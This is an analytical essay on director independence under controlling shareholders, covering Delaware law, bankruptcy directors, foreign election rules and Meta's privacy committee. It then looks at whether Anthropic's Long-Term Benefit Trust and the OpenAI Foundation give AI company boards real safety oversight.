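In companies with a controlling shareholder, the law relies on independent directors to check deals between the company and that shareholder. If the company buys a building from the controlling shareholder at an inflated price, the other shareholders bear part of the cost. But the controlling shareholder elects the directors who review the purchase, decides whether to reappoint them and can usually dismiss them. Bebchuk and Hamdani argue that this gives the directors a reason to please the controlling shareholder and no matching reason to protect anyone else.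 The other shareholders cannot reward a director who defends them or remove one who doesn't. Directors may also feel grateful to the shareholder who gave them the job.

Shareholders rarely threaten directors openly. In a case about the fruit company Dole, a Delaware court described how the controlling shareholder and a senior executive forced out an outside director who had opposed the shareholder's offer. A shareholder with good lawyers would give some other reason for the dismissal. Directors who know they can be removed may comply without being threatened, which makes the effect of the shareholder's power hard to measure.

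Some evidence comes from companies without a controlling shareholder. Bebchuk and Hamdani cite a 1999 study by Shivdasani and Yermack, which found that when chief executives help choose directors, companies pick people who are less likely to monitor the chief executive aggressively. Stock exchanges now make most listed companies leave nominations to independent directors, but they exempt companies with a controlling shareholder. This exemption is hard to justify if the aim is independence, because a controlling shareholder can choose the directors outright, which is more power than a chief executive has.

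### Duty, reputation and the rights of owners

One reply is that directors owe their duties to the company and all its shareholders, whoever appointed them. Bebchuk and Hamdani accept that duty and professional pride affect how directors behave, but argue that if these were enough, company law would not need most of its other safeguards. Duties are also hard to enforce, because a director who approves a bad deal to keep their seat can leave the same written record as one who made an honest mistake.

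Directors might also resist pressure to protect their reputations, but a controlling shareholder who is choosing a director may prefer one known for being cooperative. Lin (2019), in *Beyond Beholden*, challenges the usual focus on whether a director owes the controlling shareholder for a past favour or fears retaliation, and calls for closer scrutiny of relationships that begin after a deal. A director with no past ties might still hope for a future job. Strampelli (2018) distinguishes independence in appearance from independence in mind, and argues that directors need incentives to achieve the second.

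The most fundamental objection is that directors ought to answer to the owners. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon (2024) argue in *Control and Its Discontents* that Delaware's courts had grown too suspicious of controlling shareholders, particularly when they act as shareholders and not as managers. A controlling shareholder with a large stake loses heavily if the company does badly, so it has good reason to supervise the managers. Bebchuk and Hamdani partly agree. They would leave controlling shareholders in charge of business strategy and restrict them only where their interests conflict with those of other investors.

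This defence is strong when the controlling shareholder bears the losses from a bad decision. It is weaker when founders own a small part of the company but control it through shares with extra votes, and weaker still when a product may harm people who own no shares.

Ordinary independent directors can still be useful. Bebchuk and Hamdani cite studies from Korea, Taiwan, India and China which suggest that adding them to controlled companies can raise the share price. These studies measure benefits to investors, so they don't show whether such directors would protect anyone else.

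### Directors hired for a bankruptcy

Some of the most detailed evidence on how appointment affects directors' independence comes from failing companies. An American company that cannot pay its debts can reorganise under Chapter 11 of the bankruptcy code, usually with its board still in charge. Its creditors may accuse the owner, often a private equity fund, of unlawfully taking money out of the company. The existing directors have a conflict of interest, so the company appoints one or two new directors with no apparent ties to the owner and lets them investigate or settle the claims.

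Ellias, Kamar and Kastiel studied these "bankruptcy directors" in *The Rise of Bankruptcy Directors* (2023). Of 770 large companies that filed for Chapter 11 between 2004 and 2019, they found the necessary court documents for 454. In 78 cases, the company told the court it had such directors. The share making this claim rose from 3.7% in 2004 to 48.3% in 2019. Shareholders usually appointed the directors, often on the advice of the company's bankruptcy lawyers and without consulting creditors.

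Unsecured creditors, who have no claim on particular assets, recovered an average of 28% of their money at companies with bankruptcy directors and 37% at the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. After Ellias and colleagues allowed for the companies' debts, industry, ownership and year of filing, recoveries were about 20% lower at companies with bankruptcy directors, and this result was significant.

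The luxury retailer Neiman Marcus shows how such a director can affect a settlement. Its private equity owners had moved a valuable online business, MyTheresa, out of creditors' reach. Shortly before the company filed for bankruptcy, they appointed two directors, each for $250,000 plus $500 an hour. One resigned after a judge criticised him as unprepared. The other, Scott Vogel, agreed a settlement worth about $172 million, although the creditors' committee had valued the claims at close to $1 billion.

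The committee accepted the settlement, but its lawyer said Vogel's private talks with the owners had ruined the committee's bargaining position. The owners replied that nobody had offered more than $500 million for MyTheresa a year earlier. Four months after Neiman Marcus left bankruptcy, the owners listed MyTheresa on the stock market at a value of $2.2 billion. Neither side could have known that price during the talks, so it doesn't prove Vogel was biased.

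Ellias and colleagues suspect an "auditioning bias", in which directors try to please the people who might hire them next. The jobs are short, and a few private equity funds and law firms generate most of the demand. Fifteen people in the study had held a total of 252 independent directorships, many at companies in or near bankruptcy. One testified that he wasn't sure whether he was serving on more than forty boards. Two law firms, Kirkland & Ellis and Weil, represented 47% of the bankrupt companies where the researchers found one of the fifteen on the board.

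The main objection is that companies may appoint bankruptcy directors when they expect an especially difficult case, in which creditors would recover less whoever sat on the board. Ellias and colleagues concede that they could not measure every such difficulty. They also found no additional effect for directors known to have investigated the owners, so the data do not show that soft settlements caused the losses.

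According to *The Rise of Bankruptcy Directors and the Evolution of Corporate Governance* (2026), supporters say these directors bring expertise that existing directors often lack. Supporters also say the directors save time, but Ellias and colleagues found no significant difference in how long cases lasted or how many objections creditors filed. The benefits were described as "hotly contested" in material for a 2024 session of the American Bankruptcy Institute, a professional body.

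The study's evidence about hiring is stronger than its evidence about harm. It shows that a director with no past ties to the owner can pass the usual independence test and still depend for future work on a small circle that includes the owner's lawyers. Specialist safety directors could end up in the same position if a few AI companies and investors hired most of them.

Ellias and colleagues propose that courts treat a bankruptcy director as independent only if an overwhelming majority of the creditors at risk support the appointment. Creditors can vote on this because the court knows who they are and how much each is owed, but the people an unsafe product might injure usually cannot be identified in advance.

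### The replaced managers of General Growth

An independent person's veto gives little protection if the owner can replace that person before the veto is needed. General Growth Properties, an American company, owned many of its shopping centres through separate subsidiaries. Lenders wanted each subsidiary to stay out of bankruptcy even if the parent failed. As Cook-Dubin explains, some of the subsidiaries' founding documents therefore required the unanimous consent of one or more independent directors or managers before a bankruptcy filing.

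In April 2009, General Growth and 387 related companies filed for bankruptcy. According to Mondaq's *GGP Ruling Exposes Weaknesses in Popular Bankruptcy Remote SPE Structures*, lenders complained that the group had replaced the independent directors just before the filing. The lenders asked the court to dismiss the cases of several subsidiaries, which had strong cash flows and had not defaulted on their loans.

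Judge Allan Gropper refused, ruling that the subsidiaries' managers, including the independent ones, had broken no law or duty by approving the filings (Law Journal Newsletters, 2009). According to Holland & Knight (2009), the lenders had mistakenly believed that the independent-director clauses would protect them. The managers of a solvent company owed their duties to the company and its shareholders, so the lenders could not count on them to vote against a filing for the lenders' sake.

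Lenders responded by asking for advance notice before a borrower replaced an independent manager, and for limits on the reasons for doing so. These terms guard against sudden replacement, but they can't guarantee how the manager will vote. A safety director with an approval right needs the same protection, along with a legal duty that allows the director to put safety ahead of profit. Directors of a public benefit corporation have much more freedom to do that than directors of an ordinary company.

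### How Delaware courts judge independence

In Delaware's courts, a director chosen by a controlling shareholder can still count as independent. In *Aronson v. Lewis* (1984), the state's Supreme Court required some further reason to doubt such a director's independence. The issue often arises when a shareholder sues on the company's behalf. The board normally decides whether the company should sue, so the shareholder must first show that too many directors could not judge the claim impartially.

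*Beam v. Stewart* (2004) set a high standard for challenging a director's independence. Martha Stewart, the television presenter and businesswoman, held 94% of the votes in her company. A shareholder sued over the damage that her sale of shares in another business had done to the company, and argued that several directors were not independent because they were her friends. The Delaware Supreme Court held that neither her votes nor ordinary friendship was enough. The shareholder needed facts suggesting that a director would rather risk their own reputation than their relationship with Stewart.

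A year earlier, in *In re Oracle*, Vice Chancellor Leo Strine had found that social ties did matter. Shareholders accused several of Oracle's directors, including its founder Larry Ellison, of insider trading. Oracle set up a committee of two Stanford professors to investigate, and it recommended dropping the case. One of the accused directors also taught at Stanford, another was a major donor, and Ellison had given money to the university and discussed giving more. Strine thought these connections would weigh on anyone asked to accuse colleagues and benefactors of a serious wrong, even though the professors had secure jobs and had not taken bribes.

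The rulings in *Oracle* and *Beam* differ partly because of who had the burden of proof. Oracle's committee had to prove its independence, while the shareholder in *Beam* had to give reasons for doubting the directors' independence. The same friendship can therefore lead a court to reject a committee's recommendation when the committee has the burden, but make no difference when the shareholder has it.

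In *Sandys v. Pincus* (2016), a shareholder met the harder test. Mark Pincus controlled the games company Zynga and owned a private plane jointly with one of its directors. The Supreme Court thought that people who own a plane together are probably very close friends, so it allowed the lawsuit to continue.

Bebchuk and Hamdani object that in all these cases the courts look for a tie beyond the board seat, although the seat itself gives the director a reason to comply. The courts have recognised this when a controlling shareholder buys out all the others. Strine once compared the independent directors in such a buyout to small chimpanzees who could hardly stop a huge gorilla from taking the last bananas. Bebchuk and Hamdani reply that independent directors are no better able to resist a controlling shareholder in other transactions.

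### What SB 21 changed

In March 2025, Delaware made it easier for companies to rely on independent directors. The law, SB 21, amended section 144 of the Delaware Code to protect certain deals with controlling shareholders from most lawsuits for breach of duty. A deal can qualify if a committee of at least two disinterested directors, with the power to reject it, approves it in good faith and without gross negligence. It can also qualify if disinterested shareholders approve it by a majority of the votes they cast. Earlier case law had required both approvals, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21*. A deal in which a controlling shareholder takes the company private still needs both for this protection, unless it is shown to be fair.

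SB 21 also introduced a presumption that directors who meet the stock exchange's independence tests are disinterested, even if the controlling shareholder nominated and elected them. For a deal with that shareholder, the board has to apply the tests as if the shareholder were the company. A recent employee of the shareholder would fail, but a friend might pass. Someone who challenged the friend's independence in court might need evidence as strong as the shared aeroplane.

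Thomas Rutledge, a Clearway Energy shareholder, challenged SB 21 in a lawsuit over the company's $117 million asset purchase, which involved its controlling shareholder. He argued that the law unconstitutionally limited the Court of Chancery's powers and that it wiped out claims shareholders already had (Mondaq, *SB 21 Survives*). The Delaware Supreme Court rejected both arguments on February 27, 2026 (Reed Smith, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21*, 2026), in a unanimous decision (Paul, Weiss, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds DGCL 144 Amendments*). SB 21 therefore also covers earlier deals, except those already in court by February 17, 2025.

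Under SB 21, two directors whom the controlling shareholder picked can clear most of that shareholder's deals. The court decided that the legislature was entitled to allow this, without deciding whether it was wise. Bebchuk and Hamdani had wanted courts to defer only to directors whom the other investors had helped to choose.

For a safety director, the law's limited scope matters more than its presumptions. The special rules apply when a controlling shareholder gets a benefit that other shareholders do not. A profitable product benefits all shareholders in proportion to their shares, so a court would normally treat its release as an ordinary business decision and have little reason to ask whether the directors were independent of the controlling shareholder.

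### Giving other shareholders a vote

Bebchuk and Hamdani propose that every company with a controlling shareholder should have at least two "enhanced-independence" directors, whom the other shareholders help to choose. These directors would decide on conflicts of interest but would always be a minority of the board. For each of appointment, re-election and dismissal, the other shareholders could have no say, a veto or the sole decision, which gives 27 combinations. Bebchuk and Hamdani favour a joint decision on the first appointment and would let the other shareholders alone decide on re-election and dismissal.

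Israel comes close to this. A public company must have at least two external directors with no ties to its controlling shareholder. They can serve up to three terms of three years. A candidate for a first term needs a majority of all votes cast. The candidate must also either win a majority among the shareholders who are neither controlling nor personally interested, or face votes against from those shareholders totalling no more than 2% of all the company's votes. The serving director or a holder of 1% of the votes can then propose another term. The same group of shareholders can keep the director against the controlling shareholder's wishes if a majority of their votes are in favour and those favourable votes exceed 2% of the company's total.

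Bebchuk and Hamdani both advised the Israeli government on these reforms, so they are hardly neutral. But they cite Hamdani's own research with Yishay Yafeh, which found that Israeli institutional investors did not vote on directors even when the law let them veto the controlling shareholder's candidates. An unused veto may still discourage a controlling shareholder from nominating someone obviously unsuitable, but it is unlikely to make directors feel accountable to other investors.

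Britain has used a double vote to elect some independent directors since 2014. If one shareholder controls at least 30% of the votes in a covered company, each independent director needs a majority of all the votes and a separate majority of the other shareholders' votes. If the two results conflict, the company can hold another vote between 90 and 120 days later, which is decided by a majority of all the votes. The rule originally covered companies with a "premium" listing, and the regulator kept it when that category was merged into a new one in July 2024. The double vote does not apply to dismissal, so a shareholder with more than half the votes can still remove an independent director during a term.

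In Italy, shareholders vote for competing lists of candidates, called slates. At least one seat goes to the most popular minority slate, provided it has no link to the winning one. Bebchuk and Hamdani cite a 2013 study that found investors had submitted minority slates in 40% of board elections, and research by Marchetti and colleagues that documents an effect of this system on boardroom dissent. A single minority director can record an objection but needs allies to win a vote.

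From 1976 until the mid-1980s, the American Stock Exchange required companies with two classes of voting shares to let the class with fewer votes per share elect at least a quarter of the board. Twenty-six such companies, including The New York Times, still met this standard in 2012.

Critics worry that a large outside investor could use these rights to extract favours from the controlling shareholder. Bebchuk and Hamdani reply that the investor would still have to persuade most of the other shareholders, who would lose money if the company suffered.

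### An independent director against a 60% shareholder

Suppose a listed company has 100 million votes and its founder holds 60 million. Ines Duarte, an independent director, helps block the company's purchase of some land from the founder at a high price. The founder wants to replace her at the next election. The other shareholders cast 30 million of their 40 million votes, 24 million for Duarte and 6 million with the founder.

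| Election rule | How the votes count | What happens to Duarte |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Delaware election | She loses by 66 million to 24 million | She leaves the board |
| British double vote | She wins among the other shareholders, 24 million to 6 million, but loses the overall vote | She fails to win re-election |
| Israeli re-election of an external director | The founder's votes do not count, so she wins by 24 million to 6 million | She stays, if she has served fewer than three terms |
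| Italian slates | The founder's slate wins most seats, and the leading minority slate wins at least one | She stays if she heads that minority slate |

The British rule gives Duarte's supporters some leverage. They can reject the founder's replacement in the separate vote, and the founder has to wait at least 90 days to appoint that person with a simple majority. The delay might encourage the founder to propose someone acceptable to both sides, but it does not keep Duarte on the board. In Israel, Duarte can propose herself for another term, or a holder of 1% of the votes can propose her. In Italy, a shareholder with a large enough holding has to submit a slate that includes her.

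Suppose Duarte had instead opposed a profitable product because it might injure people outside the company. The other shareholders would share the profits, so perhaps only 9 million of their votes would be for her and 21 million against. She would lose under the Delaware, British and Israeli rules. She might keep her seat in Italy, but only if her supporters submitted a slate and no other minority slate got more votes.

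These election rules move power from one shareholder to the others, which helps when shareholders disagree. For example, some large funds own shares across most of the economy and might oppose a product that could damage their other investments. When shareholders agree, a safety director needs either protection from them as a group or appointment by another body, such as a trust or a non-profit.

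### Long terms and dismissal for cause

A company could limit its safety director to a single long term, so that nobody could influence the director by offering or withholding reappointment. Members of the European Central Bank's executive board, for example, serve one eight-year term that can't be renewed.

Bebchuk and Hamdani think that term limits and guaranteed minimum terms can help when a controlling shareholder chooses the directors. They consider term limits harmful when only other investors elect the directors, because those investors want directors to care about re-election. A director limited to a single term is also still chosen by the same people, and may still hope for another job afterward. If the term is eight years, the company might be stuck with an incompetent director for that long. Few company boards use such terms, so there is little direct evidence of how well they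 would work.

Delaware directors normally face election every year. A company can instead have a staggered board, with up to three groups of directors elected in turn, so that each director serves for up to three years. For a longer term, the charter can create a class of shares whose holders elect a particular director, and can set a different term for that seat. The director's independence then depends as much on who holds those shares as on the length of the term.

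A long term does little to protect a director's independence if shareholders can end it whenever they like. Under the Delaware Code, shareholders with a majority of the votes can ordinarily remove a director with or without cause. On a staggered board, they need cause unless the charter provides otherwise. Cause usually means something like serious misconduct or an inability to do the job, so a director's vote against the founder's plans would not qualify.

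If Duarte's company had a staggered board with three-year terms, she could expect to keep her seat for almost three years if she opposed the founder in her first month, but for only a month if she did so a month before her term ended. A long term and removal only for cause are therefore much more useful together. Both also need the charter's protection, but a founder with 60% of the votes and a friendly board could amend the charter, so even that might fail.

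The founder could also leave Duarte on the board but have the other directors remove her from the safety committee, so her committee seat needs protection as well as her directorship.

### Meta's privacy committee

In 2019, Meta, then called Facebook, agreed to settle accusations by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, that it had deceived users about their privacy. The settlement, which a court approved in 2020, required the company to pay $5 billion and set up a privacy committee of independent directors. An independent nominating committee chooses the members. Removing one takes more than a simple majority, so Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive and controlling shareholder, cannot do it alone.

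The order also protects the people who inform the committee. Meta must appoint compliance officers to run its privacy programme. The committee approves these officers and only it can remove them, so the chief executive cannot fire them for bringing bad news. An outside assessor reviews the programme and reports to the committee every quarter. Boeing's and Blue Bell's directors had no comparable protection for their sources of information before the accidents at their companies.

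Zuckerberg still has most of the votes in Meta's annual board elections. He can't easily dismiss a committee member during the year, but he can vote in a replacement at the next annual meeting. His votes also elect the independent directors who sit on the nominating committee. The committee is stronger than an ordinary board committee mainly because Meta cannot abolish it without the government's agreement, and a regulator can take Meta back to court if it ignores the order.

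There is no good measure of how much the committee has improved privacy. In May 2023, the FTC accused Meta of breaking the order and said the outside assessor had found gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme. Meta disputed this. The assessor's findings suggest that the order produced information management could not suppress, but the committee's independence had not been enough to fix the problems by then.

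## Does it help if a trust or a non-profit fills the seats?

A company can let a body with a public purpose, rather than ordinary shareholders, fill some or all of its board seats. A director like Ines Duarte, who opposed a profitable product because it might injure outsiders, could then keep her seat even if every shareholder wanted her gone, as long as the body that appointed her still supported her.

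If a trust or non-profit appoints the directors, its own independence also matters, because somebody has to choose the people who run it. It normally has no vote at board meetings. Unless the company has given it further powers, it can affect a product only by choosing, advising and replacing directors.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust fills four of the company's seven board seats and has no financial stake in the company. The OpenAI Foundation fills every seat on the board of OpenAI's for-profit company, but it also owns a large part of that company.

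### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic (2023) justified the trust by pointing to externalities, which are effects on people who took no part in a transaction. A member of the public harmed by an AI model usually lacks a customer's power to refuse to buy or demand a lower price. As a public benefit corporation (PBC), Anthropic may take that person's interests into account, but only stockholders can elect, remove or sue its directors. The trust was meant to make some directors answer to somebody other than those stockholders.

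Anthropic created a special class of shares, Class T, which only its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds. The shares let the trust elect and remove a set number of directors, but they pay nothing and generally carry no vote on other matters. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) calls the trust the company's main innovation on the ordinary public benefit corporation.

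The trust is a "purpose trust" under Delaware law, so it serves a stated purpose rather than particular beneficiaries. Its purpose, like Anthropic's, is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The trustees must use their powers to ensure the company strikes the balance PBC law requires.

Class T stock also has "protective provisions". Venture investors' provisions of the same name give them vetoes, but those Anthropic described in 2023 require the company only to notify the trust of certain actions that could significantly alter the company or its business. This gives the trustees time to object or replace directors, without requiring their approval for the action.

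### Who the trustees are

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. One of them was Paul Christiano, who now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect new trustees.

Only one of the original five trustees, Neil "Buddy" Shah, remained when Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Shah chairs the trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, names three others: Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty. Anthropic (2026) had announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, was joining the trust, but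 he was not among the four.

Bernanke joined in June and Stubbs in October, so two of the four trustees had served for less than five months. All four are distinguished, but none is best known for work on AI safety, one of the fields in which Anthropic says the trust should have expertise. Four trustees can also split two against two, perhaps over whether to replace a director.

### From one seat to four

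TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* reported in December 2023 that Anthropic's trust elected one of the company's five directors and would eventually elect three. Anthropic had promised that the trust would choose a majority within four years. It said it was waiting because a young company works better with few people to consult, and because a slow start would leave time to correct mistakes in an untried structure.

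The board later grew to seven seats. On April 14, 2026, the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, according to an announcement reproduced in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). His appointment gave directors chosen by the trust a majority, with four of the seven seats.

Four out of seven is the smallest possible majority. If one of the four resigns, the remaining directors can split three to three until the trust fills the seat. If one of the four sides with the founders, the founders' side wins, so the trust's appointees have little power when they vote separately.

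### Five classes of shares

Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned stock market listing, the company will have five classes of common stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Any claim on profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders, which holds the only share | 50.1% on general matters | No |
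| T | The trust, which holds the only share | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |

In mid-November, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) proposed offering 825 million Class A shares at $70 to $78 each. The prospectus warns buyers that they generally won't be able to affect the outcome of any stockholder vote.

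### The founders' single share

The trust controls only the seats assigned to it. Founder LLC, the founders' company, holds the Class F share and so decides nearly everything else that stockholders vote on, including the election of the other three directors. Issuing more Class A stock cannot dilute that share's 50.1% of the vote.

Each founder who remains in Founder LLC has one vote on how to use the share (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO*). While all seven remain, any four can direct it (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). Dario Amodei, the chief executive, therefore can't control the company alone, unlike a founder who owns most of the votes. But the share lapses only after the number of founders in Founder LLC has stayed below three for 90 days, so if the group shrank to three, two people could direct a majority of the stockholder vote.

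Those votes far exceed the founders' financial stake. The prospectus attributes about 1.7 billion Class A shares to the seven founders, including some options and other rights. Lichtenberg reports that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, which implies a total of around 17 billion. On these figures, the founders own about 10% of Anthropic. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their holding, which would reduce the group's stake to about 2% but leave its 50.1% of the votes unchanged.

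Founders who give the money away have less financial reason to rush out a product. Giving it away also weakens the usual argument for controlling shareholders, which is that they bear much of the loss from their own bad decisions.

The seven founders may not reach a majority. If one leaves, the other six can tie, and even seven can split three ways over candidates for a board seat. When there is no majority, the Class F share votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares. For example, if six founders split three to three over a proposal and the Class A votes are 70% against and 30% in favour, the Class F share also splits 70 to 30 and the proposal fails. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a lawyer's commentary on the filing, expresses surprise at this rule, which lets public shareholders break the tie.

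The founder share was not in Anthropic's first draft prospectus, according to Legal 500's comparison of the successive drafts. CNA's *Anthropic seeks Palantir-style voting control for seven co-founders ahead of IPO* reported on September 24, 2026 that the company was asking its shareholders to approve the change. The prospectus calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

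Outside investors lose influence under the new terms. In 2023 Anthropic created a board seat for its newer investors to fill, so that they would always have a representative. After the listing, the founders will have enough votes to decide every seat that the trust does not fill.

### Why the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive

Anthropic's chief executive answers to the board, not to stockholders such as the trust. A company spokesperson told TheWrap in 2023 that the trust could not remove the chief executive, the president or any other employee, even once it had all its seats. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reaches the same conclusion from the 2026 prospectus. According to Popular AI, the prospectus also denies the trust any authority over strategy or day-to-day management.

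The trust can still bring about a dismissal indirectly. If the trustees lost confidence in Dario Amodei, they could ask the four directors they had appointed to vote for his removal. If all seven directors voted and the other three opposed the motion, it would need all four votes to pass. If one of the four refused, the trust could replace that director and the board could vote again. The founders could not use their 50.1% to protect Amodei, because it does not let them elect or remove the trust's directors.

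In 2024 Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told TIME (*How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*) that what happened at OpenAI could not happen at Anthropic. He had told worried investors and customers the same around Thanksgiving 2023, shortly after OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman. But Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that she could imagine a similar crisis there.

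Hadfield's view is easier to defend. The extra step gives the trustees time to reconsider and requires two groups to agree, so a dismissal during an ordinary quarrel is less likely. But a determined trust could still get a founder dismissed, as OpenAI's directors did, and would then run the same risk that the staff might leave with the founder. Anthropic's seven founders have stayed together since they left OpenAI, so several of them might well resign at once.

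Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, reports from the prospectus that Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. With that much money, the board would not need to reassure investors within days, so one of OpenAI's weaknesses in 2023 would matter less. Anthropic would still need cloud computing from Google, Amazon and Microsoft, with which it has contracts worth about $250 billion in total.

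### Who can change the trust's powers

A trust that can replace directors offers little protection if the people it is supposed to check can abolish it. Under Delaware's ordinary procedure for changing a charter, the board must approve an amendment before stockholders vote on it. A class of stock also gets a separate vote on any change that would harm its special rights. The trust's four directors could therefore refuse to propose such an amendment, and the trust could vote against it as the only holder of Class T stock.

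Anthropic deliberately included "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' agreement. The required majority would rise as the trust gained seats, because there would be more experience to rely on and more at stake. When Anthropic described these provisions in 2023, it said it expected the trustees to agree to most changes.

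The announcement did not give the percentages. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, by Zach Stein-Perlman, examines the company's charter and its earlier versions, which Stein-Perlman obtained from the State of Delaware after previously suggesting that the trust might be powerless. The charter required any amendment that modified the trust to reach a "Transfer Approval Threshold", a defined level of stockholder support. Stein-Perlman considered these voting thresholds the only new information in the document that was moderately important, and was slightly reassured to find nothing worse, but still had the original concerns.

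Those thresholds are from the company's years as a private business. The new share classes change who has the votes, and Mowshowitz concludes from the October prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The employees' votes would come from Class E stock, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the Anthropic shares they have pledged to charity.

Mowshowitz's interpretation is plausible, but the cover of the prospectus supports only part of it. The cover confirms that Class E stock goes to employees other than the co-founders and that it votes on "certain limited matters". It doesn't say whether changing the trust is one of those matters or what majority is required. Popular AI describes the Class E votes as covering specified protections, which would fit a rule that the founders can't change the trust unless the employees agree.

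If the interpretation is right, the employees' vote could either protect the trust or help defeat it. Staff who joined Anthropic because they worried about dangerous AI might refuse to help the founders weaken the trust. Those who have pledged their shares to charity also have less to gain personally from a higher share price. But employees work for the founders, and at OpenAI in 2023, almost the entire staff supported a popular chief executive against the directors who had dismissed him.

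The trust's control of its own seats may have an exception too. The prospectus says the trust "generally" elects and removes the Class T directors, and Mowshowitz describes one of those seats as "trickier". Because the board has seven members, limiting the trust's choice for even one of its four seats could decide who has a majority.

When too few founders remain, the Class F share disappears, and the Class E shares expire with it. Anthropic will then have a staggered board with three-year terms, as KSL reports. Public investors will be able to decide elections for the seats the trust does not control, and the trust will keep its majority unless the company has changed the trust's powers by then. KSL also reports that, according to the prospectus, Class T stock might pass to someone who does not share Anthropic's mission. The directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit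 provisions, but the law gives them wide discretion in how they do so.

### The OpenAI Foundation's power over seats

The OpenAI Foundation has more power over its company's board than the trust has over Anthropic's. Under the commitments OpenAI made to Delaware and California in October 2025, the Foundation alone can appoint the for-profit company's directors, and it can also remove them. No founder or investor can therefore fill a seat independently of the Foundation.

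But nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the for-profit company's board, so most of the people who hold that power would have to use it on themselves. Suppose the company's board released a dangerous model and the Foundation considered replacing the company's directors. The motion would need six votes if all 11 Foundation directors attended. Zico Kolter and Christiano, the two who serve only the Foundation, would need votes from at least four of the nine directors responsible for the release.

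An advantage of the overlap is that the nine shared directors receive the for-profit company's board papers and can question its managers directly. This makes it hard for the Foundation to claim that it wasn't told about a problem. A separate body of part-time trustees may not hear about one until the company chooses to report it.

To keep the boards somewhat separate, the attorneys general required that, within a year of the restructuring, the Foundation have at least one director besides the chair of the safety committee who did not sit on the for-profit company's board. Christiano's appointment in September 2026 met that requirement about seven weeks before the deadline. Two such directors can support each other and put an objection on record, but they are still a small minority. The rule probably matters more on the safety committee, where they have two of the five votes.

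The Foundation also has a financial interest that Anthropic's trust lacks. It owned roughly a quarter of the for-profit company after the restructuring. If delaying a model reduced the company's value by $10 billion, the Foundation would have about $2.5 billion less to spend on charity. Its directors would not lose that money personally, and on safety questions the directors of the for-profit company may consider only the mission. Still, a director could sincerely believe that a higher share price helps humanity by paying for more grants. Anthropic's trustees can't make that argument because their share has no claim on the company's money.

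### Directors whose companies are customers

Critics have also questioned the independence of some OpenAI directors because of their other businesses. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, co-founded Sierra, which sells AI agents for customer service built partly on OpenAI's models. Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe app offers access to models from OpenAI and its competitors. OpenAI has called directors independent if they own no equity in it, regardless of business relationships like these.

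A customer's interests can differ from the public's. Sierra could benefit from lower prices or the early release of a better model, but it also needs OpenAI's models to be reliable, so it wouldn't always gain from a faster release. A director can step aside when the board discusses a contract with the director's own company, but a chair who stepped aside from every decision about a major new model would have little left to do.

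Stock exchanges do set limits on such relationships. On the New York Stock Exchange, a director employed by a customer does not count as independent if the customer's payments in any of the last three years exceeded $1 million or 2% of the customer's revenue, whichever is greater. Because the limit rises with the customer's revenue, a large customer can make payments that matter to the AI company without exceeding it. A start-up with revenue of $100 million would reach the limit at $2 million, while a drug company with revenue of $50 billion could pay up to $1 billion a year without affecting its executive's status.

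### The trust and the Foundation compared

| | Anthropic's trust | The OpenAI Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Selection of its members | Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, who elect new ones | The Foundation's directors choose new directors |
| Company seats it fills | Four of seven | All |
| Removal of directors | Those in its own seats | All |
| Financial stake in the company | None | About a quarter at the restructuring |
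| Overlap with the company's board | None of the trustees named in October 2026 is a director | Nine of 11 Foundation directors |
| Changes to its powers | Possible without the trustees' consent, by founders and employees together on Mowshowitz's reading | OpenAI cannot end its agreement with California without the state's written consent |
| Disclosure | The prospectus describes the share classes and their votes | The commitments to the two states are public, but the contract between the Foundation and the company is not |

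Anthropic better separates the people who appoint directors from the people who run the company, but OpenAI has better outside enforcement. If Anthropic's founders and employees weakened the trust through a procedure the charter allowed, a member of the public could do nothing about it. California's attorney general could take OpenAI to court for removing the Foundation's power to appoint directors, but would first have to find out what had happened and be willing to act.

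OpenAI also gives the Foundation's safety committee a power over the company's decisions, whereas Anthropic has announced nothing similar for its trust. To stop a model, Anthropic's trustees would have to persuade or replace directors in time. The fastest way would be to have already appointed directors who shared the trustees' view of what was too dangerous to release.

### Stability and flexibility

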